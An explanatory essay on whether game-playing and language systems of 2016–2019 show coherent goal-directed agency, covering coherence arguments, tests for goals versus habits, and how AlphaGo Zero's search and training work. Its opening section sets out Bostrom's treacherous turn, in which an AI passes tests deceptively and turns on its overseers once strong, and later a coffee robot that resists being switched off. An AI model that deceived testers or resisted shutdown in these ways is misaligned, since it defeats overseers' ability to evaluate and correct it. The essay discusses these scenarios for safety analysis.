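# Deep learning systems of the late 2010s as evidence for and against coherent AI agency

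## What were these systems, and why were they read as evidence about future AI?

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco published a series of deep learning systems. *Deep learning* is the training of large neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and MuZero played difficult games at or above the level of the best humans, and GPT-2 wrote passable English prose. These systems were not built to settle questions about AI safety, but people who worried about advanced AI studied them closely because an argument about the future had come to depend on whether an AI is a *coherent agent* or a *bundle of heuristics*. A coherent agent makes choices that fit one consistent set of aims across situations and over time. A bundle of heuristics is a collection of many learned rules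 of the form "in situations like this, do that", with no common goal behind them.

The argument came from philosophy. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a period in which AI drives cars and trains and runs military robots. Smarter systems cause fewer accidents because they make fewer errors of judgement, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a far more general AI in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and releases it. The AI then makes what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns on its overseers once it can succeed. The tests gave no warning because an AI with bad aims would also have reason to pass them.

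The story assumes that the AI has goals reaching beyond its present task, keeps them over time, and plans around the people watching it. Bostrom's variants depend on these assumptions to different degrees. In one, the AI does not mind being shut down because it expects the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It therefore malfunctions in a reassuring way so that the engineers will trust the next system too much. This requires a goal that extends beyond the AI's own existence. In another variant, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy does useful work until it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. If the AI is by then too powerful to stop, it does not need to hide anything and needs only a goal that stays fixed while its methods change.

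Even a long record of good behaviour is only weak evidence against an argument of this form, so doubters asked instead whether real AI systems were heading towards lasting goals and long plans at all. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, from late 2018, raised the possibility that people simply assume that any system whose clever behaviour they do not understand is pursuing a goal, and then extend this assumption to extreme scenarios, where they should be much less sure of it. In 2014 there was little to check such intuitions against. The strongest chess programs judged positions by features that human experts had written in by hand, so people knew where their skill came from. Deep learning produced strong players whose methods nobody had written down and their makers could not simply read off the finished network.

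### Basic terms

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses two tic-tac-toe players to illustrate a contrast that recurs throughout the dispute. The first player is a program that uses *search*, which means it tries every sequence of moves and replies to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. With the right entries in the table, the two play identically. If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the first player can search under the new rule and still play perfectly, while the second keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. Search is one form of *planning*, which means choosing an action by working out what would follow from the alternatives.

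A *neural network* is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For tic-tac-toe, the contents of the nine squares go in as numbers, the network multiplies and adds them in layers, and nine probabilities come out, one for each square. This makes the network a *policy*, a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. The network can also output a *value estimate*, a prediction of how well things will go from the current position. AlphaZero counted a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. On this scale, a position that the player wins 70% of the time, draws 20% and loses 10% has the value 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6.

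Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. The simplest method is imitation, in which the network learns to predict the moves in records of human games. In *reinforcement learning*, the network plays the game itself, and training makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward, such as +1 for a win. An *episode* is one self-contained run of the task, here a game from the empty board to the result, after which everything resets. In *self-play*, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the same network, so it improves along with the player and no human is needed. Reinforcement learning is *model-free* when the system has no program for simulating the future, so a model-free tic-tac-toe player learns only from games it actually plays and never tries out a move first.

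A *language model* is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. If it were trained on written records of tic-tac-toe games, it would learn to continue an unfinished record plausibly. If the players were small children, it would keep making small children's mistakes, because it is trained to predict the text accurately, not to win.

A lookup table is practical for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10<sup>47</sup> positions for chess and about 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, or Japanese chess. No table could hold that many, so a network has to respond sensibly to positions it has never encountered. It may do this by something like looking ahead, or by learned responses general enough to cover the new position. An observer who sees only the moves cannot easily tell which.

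### The systems

AlphaGo made questions about future AI pressing because it succeeded early. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported a 5–0 win over the European champion, a result many had expected to be at least ten years away. In March 2016, according to DeepMind, the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human experts, so one could still credit its strategy to them. That explanation did not fit its successor, which *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described as starting with random moves and learning only from self-play. After three days, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

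Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied much the same method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one architecture could handle Go, chess and shogi. But the team trained a separate network for each game, so although the training method was general, no single trained network played all three.

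Video games came closer than board games to the conditions in Bostrom's story, because they are longer and hide information from the players. In Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, most of the map is hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported about 20,000 decisions in a match, compared with some 80 moves in a chess game. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of its StarCraft program, listed long-term planning among the game's main difficulties, since an early choice may not bring a benefit until late in the match. Later that year, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) described the finished version, which reached the top league of human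 players. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, ran a search during play. A network turned observations into the next action, thousands of times per match, so any planning had to happen inside the network.

The two remaining systems separated planning from general ability, with MuZero an example of the first and GPT-2 of the second. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which kept the search program but was not given the rules, so it had to learn what its moves would lead to. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way.

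| System | Task | Training signal | Search program during play? | Headline result | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Human expert games, then results of self-play | Yes | 5–0 over the European champion; 4–1 over Lee Sedol | Silver and colleagues; DeepMind |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Self-play: the winner, and the moves its own search preferred | Yes | 100–0 over the version that beat Lee Sedol | Silver and Hassabis |
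| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | As for AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No losses in 100 games against the chess program Stockfish | Silver and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five (2018–2019) | Dota 2, with 17 of 117 characters | Self-play: reward for winning and for interim gains such as kills and resources | No | 2–0 over the world champions; 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Berner and colleagues |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Human games, then wins against a league of other trained players | No | Above 99.8% of ranked human players | Vinyals and colleagues |
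| GPT-2 (2019) | Continuing a text | Next word in 40GB of web text | No | Prose coherent over a page or more; record scores on several language benchmarks | OpenAI |
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | Rewards, results, and the moves its own search preferred | Yes, in a model it learned | Matched AlphaZero without the rules; record average score on Atari | Schrittwieser and colleagues |

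OpenAI Five's 7,215 public wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. The public event tested whether people could find a reliable way to beat the system, and 29 teams won a total of 42 games. AlphaStar played its rated matches under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this does not measure how well it would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. A high rating earned this way is good evidence that a system plays well under the game's usual conditions, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when someone deliberately changes those conditions.

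### Two readings

Sceptics thought that training had filled these networks with habits. OpenAI Five played 180 years of games against itself every day. A network with that much practice will have met most kinds of situation that matter, and can respond well to each without consulting a goal. Its skill would then fail in situations its training didn't cover. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes existing AI systems as particularly bad at coping with new situations. Its example is that anyone who knows OpenAI Five learned by self-play can predict that it will struggle against tactics its own copies never tried, such as standing still to turn invisible. The forum post *AlphaStar*, from November 2019, judged DeepMind's StarCraft system "very impressive, and yet less impressive than it sounds". It argued that known forms of reinforcement learning could never produce real reasoning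 about causes, only a policy that matched the moves of someone who had reasoned. AlphaZero plainly did plan, but sceptics could answer that programmers had written its search by hand. GPT-2 wrote fluently but sometimes described fires burning under water.

Others thought these systems had learned to plan without being designed to. In announcing OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own team, had generally expected long time horizons to require fundamentally new methods. The team instead scaled up an existing algorithm, without using search or human games. The resulting players repeatedly gave up the part of the map that was easiest for them to hold in order to take over their opponents' equivalent, and passed up quick gold to control territory later. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning". In the discussion under *AlphaStar*,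 one participant pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays at a professional level with the search switched off, even in positions that never came up in training, and asked what separates that from "if I see X, I do Y". On this view, causal reasoning is another kind of computation that a large enough network can learn through training. Another participant objected that the network had learned from the choices of a search program, so its foresight might have come from the search. The reply was that search had made the learning faster and steadier without changing its nature.

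Both camps accepted the match results but disagreed about what such systems would do in conditions they had not met. The results alone could not settle this, because a player with a fixed habit of abandoning its safe territory makes the same sacrifice as one that has worked out what the sacrifice will bring. In the same way, the two tic-tac-toe players make the same moves until someone reverses the rule. Progress was also hard because people often failed to distinguish whether a system plans, whether it has a goal, and whether that goal outlasts the task.

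### Planning, goals and lasting goals

Whether a system plans depends on how it chooses its actions. The searching tic-tac-toe player and AlphaZero both plan, because they try out possible continuations before each move. But we can't tell much about a system's goals from the fact that it plans. If someone reverses the tic-tac-toe player's rule, it avoids three in a row as thoroughly as it used to seek it. Its aim comes from a rule that someone else supplied and can replace with a single line of code.

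A system is *goal-directed* if the best way to predict its behaviour in new situations is to ask what would achieve some fairly simple goal. Rewarding a system for winning does not guarantee this. The lookup table contains winning moves because whoever filled it in wanted to win, but the prediction "it will try to win" fails as soon as the rule changes. A network that had practised on thousands of variants of tic-tac-toe, with the rule as one of its inputs, might play a new variant well, and so count as goal-directed, without looking even one move ahead.

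An AI that carried out a treacherous turn, behaving well under test so that it could act differently after release, would need a goal that persisted from one episode to the next. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the current game. Giving up a queen to force mate ten moves later resembles the patience of Bostrom's AI, but the gain comes within the same game. The training offers no reward for losing one game in order to win another next week, or for playing tamely until the operators relax.

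## What would distinguish a coherent agent from a bundle of heuristics?

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless expected sufficiently advanced systems to behave like agents with consistent aims, however people trained them. They relied on the *coherence argument*, which starts from the disadvantages of having inconsistent preferences.

### The coherence argument

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays the seller a penny to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion at no charge, and then the onion for mushroom. The diner accepts both swaps and ends up with the original slice, minus a penny. This is a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy, here refusing every offer,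 does strictly better. No set of scores for the toppings could describe the diner's preferences, because onion would have to score above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion. A diner who ranked the toppings in any consistent order would avoid this loss, and the argument does not favour one order over another.

Related arguments cover uncertain outcomes. Their conclusion is that anyone who avoids dominated strategies behaves as if they had a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and chose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

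EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of option X. If someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5, then a coin flip that gives them an orange on heads and three plums on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so giving up an apple for it is a good trade.

Applying the argument to AI adds the premise that a machine much more intelligent than people could presumably notice any waste of resources that people could notice, and stop it. The machine would therefore look to human observers like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people in the field took this to mean that it would pursue goals in the dangerous sense, gathering resources and resisting interference.

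One objection to the pizza story is that a sensible diner would anticipate the last swap. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of such cases, describes a dean offering three job contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. Trading A for C, C for B and B for A, at $20 a trade, leaves the candidate with A again and $60 less. A candidate who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards. Once they had B, they would pay to trade it for A, so accepting B would leave them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they stop trading once they have C, and the dean's scheme fails.

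Even this candidate will pay if the dean makes his offers in a different order. Suppose he first asks for a fee to let them keep A, and the negotiation ends if they pay. If they refuse, he offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse that, he offers to swap A for C. The candidate knows they would accept C if it were offered, so they would accept B first, because they prefer B to C. At the start, they are therefore choosing between paying to keep A and ending up with B. They pay, although they could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

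Money-pump arguments may show that circular preferences are irrational, but that is not enough to show that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axioms of rational choice. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* points out that people in AI safety use these arguments to make that claim. It adds that the arguments' conclusions are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

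### Why every policy maximises something

In December 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty even if one grants it. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that after any history *h* of observations and actions we know what it will do next. We can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. This construction works for any policy.

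A chess program that gives away its queen whenever it could deliver checkmate perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to losing the queen and 0 to checkmate. A program that always delivers checkmate perfectly maximises a different utility function. We get each function by copying down what the program does, so it cannot help us predict a move we don't already know. Since we can construct such a function for every possible player, finding one is no evidence that the player is trying to win.

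The same move makes the pizza diner's choices consistent. If utility can depend on whole histories, the diner may prefer the history in which they trade their way back to the original slice and the seller gains a penny. *Money-Pump Arguments* addresses a version of this problem, in which someone treats "A with a fee, when I could have kept A for free" as a separate outcome from "A with a fee". If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices is inconsistent. The book's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. That may be a reasonable standard for judging people, but we can't use it to work out what a trained network will care about.

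A month before Shah's reply, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) used a similar construction to prove that a suitable reward function exists. The paper defines H as the set of histories in which an AI behaves as its user intends, and considers rewarding the AI every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. As long as H is not empty, any optimal policy for this reward behaves well. Whether a system could learn such a reward function from a reasonable amount of human feedback is a practical question, which the paper goes on to discuss.

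A co-author of that paper replied to Shah that his simpler formula fails when a task can end early. For example, a chess policy that blunders into checkmate on its fourth move earns 4 points under U. A player that avoids the blunder misses the point for the fourth move, but if the game lasts another 30 moves, it can earn a point on each by doing what the policy would have done there. Its total is 33, so the blundering policy does not maximise U. The remedy is to award 0 at every step after the player departs from the policy, which leaves the deviator with 3 points. Shah answered that he had assumed a process that never ends, where both versions of the formula work.

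The coherence argument again rules out some behavior if utility may depend only on the resulting state of the world and not on the path to it. The diner's circle then leads to the same slice with less money, which nobody who values money could rank above the starting point. But someone then has to explain why an AI would care only about results. Shah thought there might be good explanations, for instance that people will build AI to get results for them. Such explanations are claims about people and training methods, so they need separate evidence. Grace (2021) later argued against Shah, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence does exert some pressure toward goal-directedness.

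### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah instead asks whether a goal predicts what the system does in new circumstances. If someone reverses the winning rule in tic-tac-toe, "it is trying to win" still predicts the moves of the player that searches using *minimax* (picking the move whose worst possible result is best), but not those of the one that looks up its moves in a table. Fears about advanced AI depend on predictions of this kind. One such prediction is that a robot sent for coffee will resist being switched off, a situation outside its ordinary work, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

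The test has to restrict what counts as a goal, or it will be as empty as U. The essay accepts "human well-being" but excludes "follow this particular policy" and "choose actions that begin with the letter A", and it says it has no theory of where to draw the line. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding which goals count as fairly simple, as the test requires.

Predictions based on a system's goal can conflict with predictions based on how it was trained. Based on how OpenAI Five was trained, the essay forecasts that it would struggle against opponents who turn invisible, whereas someone who knew only that it plays to win would expect it to cope. The essay compares this with the history of biology. People once explained the complexity of living things by intelligent design, and the theory of natural selection then gave them much more detailed predictions.

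The essay reports no match in which anyone tried the trick. In ordinary matches, "it will do what helps it win" predicts OpenAI Five's behavior quite well. A goal can therefore predict a system's behavior well in the situations that training covered and poorly outside them, so goal-directedness depends partly on how wide that range of situations is.

Reversing the rule is also a fairer test of some systems than of others. The minimax player receives the new rule and uses it, but a table has nowhere to enter the rule, and neither does a network that has only ever played one version of the game. If such a network goes on skilfully making three in a row, it may well have a goal, just not the one we now want. (Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.) A more informative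 test keeps the goal and changes the means. On a board with a fourth row and column, a player that is trying to get three in a row can look for new ways to do it, while the table has no entries for that board.

### Looking inside, and comparing descriptions

One could instead ignore behaviour and examine how the system is built. By this standard, an agent has a representation of its preferences, a model of the world, a set of available actions, and a procedure that searches for the action that best satisfies its preferences. An engineer could then, in principle, identify an agent before it does anything surprising.

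*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives counterexamples to the structural criterion in both directions. Many humans pursue goals, but their brains have no fixed, built-in goal for them to consult when they choose. A program that searches through its possible actions for one starting with the letter A contains a search and a criterion, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The structural criterion is also hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody has labelled their parts. A network may have learned to carry out a search even if its code contains no search program.

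Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took a third approach, which compares two explanations of the same behaviour. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining an object mechanically and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In their terms a *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* usually chooses the best action for some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer gives the two explanations equal odds at the start, watches what the system does, and calculates

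P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)

Here M<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of exactly this behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M<sub>device</sub> is that probability averaged over all the rules.

They tried this on a triangle that the experimenter steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, that makes 24 situations and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one. They favoured it even more when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a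 balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions were unlikely to produce such a difficult route. Random moves were rated 92% likely to come from a device, although neither explanation fitted them well.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal explained this worse than treating it as a device, but treating it as an agent that could change goals explained it far better than either. So a system can clearly qualify as an agent by this method even if it abandons its goal halfway. A coherent agent has to meet a higher standard, because its goals must also fit together over time.

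The essay *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a related answer to Shah. It accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but counts a system as goal-directed only if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict a robot that just twitches. A program that models the world and calculates which twitches would maximise a made-up utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, most people can predict a chess program better by asking what they would do to win in its place than by working through its code.

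Shah replied that this proves too much if "best prediction" means best for a particular observer. Some of his relatives understand their laptops mainly by imagining that the laptops want things, but that is no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Another reader objected that the criterion is least helpful for judging proposed AIs, where people need it most. To find out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser, people would have to work out how it would behave, and they could then check directly whether it would deceive anyone.

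Whether a system counts as a coherent agent also depends on which explanations are compared. Orseau and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's policy network is naturally described as an agent even without its search program, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is much shorter than a list of its parameters. A stronger alternative than the parameter list is "it responds well to the kinds of position that came up in training", which is also short and predicts some failures that "it wants to win" does not.

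### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists have developed an experimental test for a similar problem in animals. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines an action as goal-directed if it both reflects knowledge of what it leads to and leads to an outcome the animal wants at the time. A habit is a response that past rewards have reinforced, regardless of what the reward is worth now.

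Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard experiment for telling goal-directed action from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike them. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing produces nothing, so it cannot learn from the new presses that the pellets have become unpleasant. If it presses less than a rat that had the pellets and the illness on separate days, it must be using what it knows about the result of pressing. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit, even though it would refuse the pellet. In a gentler version, reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill of the flavour they had been working for. Mice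 with limited training then pressed less than on days when they had filled up on another flavour, so a full stomach alone could not explain the change.

A second test changes the effect of the action but not the value of the outcome. If food starts to arrive as often without a press as with one, a goal-directed animal presses less.

Long practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, but how reliably the action is rewarded also matters. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. When only about half of the tones brought any food, the rats' pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and over 1,000 rewarded presses, although other methods had produced habits after about 360 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable, and reports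 that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control. Because an animal can press the same lever for different reasons at different times, a single test result does not establish what kind of creature it is.

Computer scientists connect the two kinds of control with two kinds of reinforcement learning. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, the habitual system stores the values of actions as if in a lookup table, which takes little computation but is slow to adjust when the world changes. The planning system uses a model of what causes what, so it can revise its choices quickly but needs more computation. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that this closely matches Shah's two tic-tac-toe players and raises the question of whether his distinction is simply the difference between systems with and without such a model.

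The match is imperfect. Habits are at least adapted to the conditions in which they formed, unlike the movements of a robot that twitches for no reason. One commenter on the essay noted that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are model-free and still seem fairly goal-directed, and suggested a continuous scale instead of two categories. Another example in the discussion was a program that escapes simple mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. The person who raised it thought the program somewhat goal-directed, although it contains no model of the maze. Orseau and colleagues had applied the label "device" to a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. An observer has a reason to credit the wall-follower with a goal after seeing it reach one exit after another, but not after seeing only its turns.

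### Three familiar machines

To show more clearly how these criteria differ, the table applies them to three simple machines: a thermostat, a phone's route planner, and a conventional chess program that searches several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by rules of thumb.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Route planner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
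| A simple goal predicts it in new conditions | Within narrow limits | Yes, where the map is right | Yes, within reach of its search |
| Contains a goal and a search | A target temperature, no search | Both | Both |
| Better described as agent or device | About equal | Agent | Agent |
| Adjusts when the outcome loses its value | Yes, through the dial | Yes, through a new destination | Partly |
| Adjusts when actions stop having their usual effect | No | Yes, if the map includes the change | Yes, if someone updates the rules |

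Describing a thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees correctly predicts that it will run the heating for longer if someone opens a window in winter. The same description fails if someone holds a candle under the sensor, because the heating goes off while the room is cold. Turning down the dial stops the heating at once, which resembles a goal-directed rat giving up the lever. But if someone disconnects the radiator, the thermostat goes on calling for heat indefinitely. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that we can sensibly describe as having a purpose. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

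If the rules change so that giving checkmate loses the game, the chess program pursues the new goal only as far ahead as it searches. It avoids giving any checkmate that its search finds, but beyond that it relies on rules of thumb that were written for the old goal and still favour having more pieces.

A route planner passes nearly every test in the table. It has a destination, searches for the best way there, and finds another route when a road closes. But it doesn't try to get a broken bridge repaired, and its goal lasts only until the journey ends. *AGI safety from first principles* raises the possibility that even superintelligent AI might have only small-scale goals, or be a tool with no goals of its own, like a calculator. Showing that game-playing systems are goal-directed is therefore not enough to show that future AI will resemble the AI Bostrom describes.

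### A checklist for the systems

Five more specific properties are easier to check against the evidence.

1. The system looks ahead when it chooses. When engineers have written a search program, the code settles this. In a network without one, researchers need signs of the calculation inside it, or behaviour that stored responses could not plausibly produce.

2. It looks far ahead. Designers often limit this in training through a *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its weight, and with 0.99 it keeps about 60%. A high factor means only that training favoured patient behaviour, which a network might also achieve with well-adapted habits.

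3. It keeps its aim when conditions change. The most useful experiments leave the goal in place and make the usual way of reaching it impossible. Skilful pursuit of the goal by a new route then counts as evidence for a stable aim, while repetition of the old moves counts against it.

4. It has an aim about the world outside the task. A chess program with such an aim might try to take computing power from other programs on the same machine in order to play better.

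5. It keeps that aim between episodes. The clearest sign would be a system that accepts a worse result in one match to gain something in a later one, when its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

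## Did AlphaGo and AlphaZero show that strong AI plans towards a goal?

AlphaGo and its successors have the first property on this list because engineers programmed them to look ahead before every move. Some observers drew much larger conclusions from their play. Judging those conclusions requires working out which parts of the play came from the programmed search, which from the reward that people chose, and which from training.

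### How the search picks a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one new position at a time. Older versions judged a position partly by playing quick games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped these trial games and relied on a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and a value estimate between −1 and +1. The search repeats the first three steps below many times and then takes the fourth.

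1. In *selection*, the program starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not examined yet.
2. In *expansion and evaluation*, the network processes the new position once. Its probabilities become the priors for the moves that lead on from there, and its value estimate becomes the verdict on the position.
3. In *backup*, the program returns along the path it took. It adds one visit to every move on the path and updates each move's average value to include the new verdict.
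4. In *play*, the program chooses a real move according to the number of visits. When it plays at full strength, it takes the move with the most.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The score that guides selection is

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far after playing move *a* in position *s*, P is the network's prior for that move, N is the number of visits to it, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and relatively few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

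Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has visited only two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a prior of 0.6 and 60 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.58, a prior of 0.1 and 10 visits. Their scores are

A: 0.50 + 0.6 × √70 / 61 ≈ 0.58

B: 0.58 + 0.1 × √70 / 11 ≈ 0.66

The program examines B next, although the network's first guess strongly favoured A. Suppose this simulation finds a good reply by the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at −0.30. B's average drops to (10 × 0.58 − 0.30) / 11 = 0.50 and its score to 0.57. A still scores 0.58, so the search returns to A. A single discovery about what would follow from B has changed what the program does, which is planning in the sense used here.

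The network's first guesses also limit which moves the planner considers. A move with a prior of 0.01 and no visits starts with an average value of 0, so in this example it scores only 0.08. With c at 1, the search would need around 3,000 simulations before trying it, though DeepMind tuned c, so the real figure would differ. In training, the program adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Further down the tree, it may never try a move to which the network gives a low prior. Much of the method's strength also comes from this selectiveness. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report that their program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, which it beat, examined 70 million.

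### Training on the results of search

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so AlphaGo Zero's training teaches the network to guess what the search will conclude. For every position in a game of self-play, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and value estimate v to reduce

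loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty for large parameters. Suppose the search gave 1,200 of its 1,600 visits to move A and 400 to move B, but the network had given A a probability of 20% and B 80%. The second part of the loss is then −0.75 log 0.2 − 0.25 log 0.8 ≈ 1.26. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network output 75% and 25%. If the network had also estimated the position at 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the first part is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The next games start from better guesses, so the search reaches better conclusions, which in turn become the new training targets. AlphaGo Zero went through 4.9 million games in its first three-day run.

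The network thus learns the results of planning without necessarily learning to plan. Silver and colleagues measured its strength without search by having it play its most probable move against complete programs. They rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Search during play? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
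| AlphaGo, as it beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, as it beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Yes | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below the program that had beaten the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors. The Elo formula predicts that the network would win about 37% of games against that program. Adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. The same formula implies that the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, which is too rare to test by playing matches. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play at a strong professional level without search during the game, but it needed search to reach superhuman strength.

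The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go is a small hint that the network learned local patterns more easily than long forced sequences, even though it had a search program to learn from throughout. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. A *ladder* is a chase across the board in which each move all but forces the next. Human players learn to follow ladders to the end very early, but AlphaGo Zero learned this only much later, to its makers' surprise.

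### What MuZero learned for itself

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could look ahead only because someone had written down the rules, which the search used to work out the board after each move. MuZero replaced these rules with a learned model in three parts. The first part turns what the system observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the move probabilities. The search runs much as before, but through hidden states instead of real positions.

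MuZero's hidden states do not have to describe the board. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves over five steps, so it could ignore anything on an Atari screen that never affects the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go. Its model also held up in much longer searches than the roughly 0.1-second ones used in training, and MuZero matched a program with perfect knowledge of the rules when both had up to ten seconds per move.

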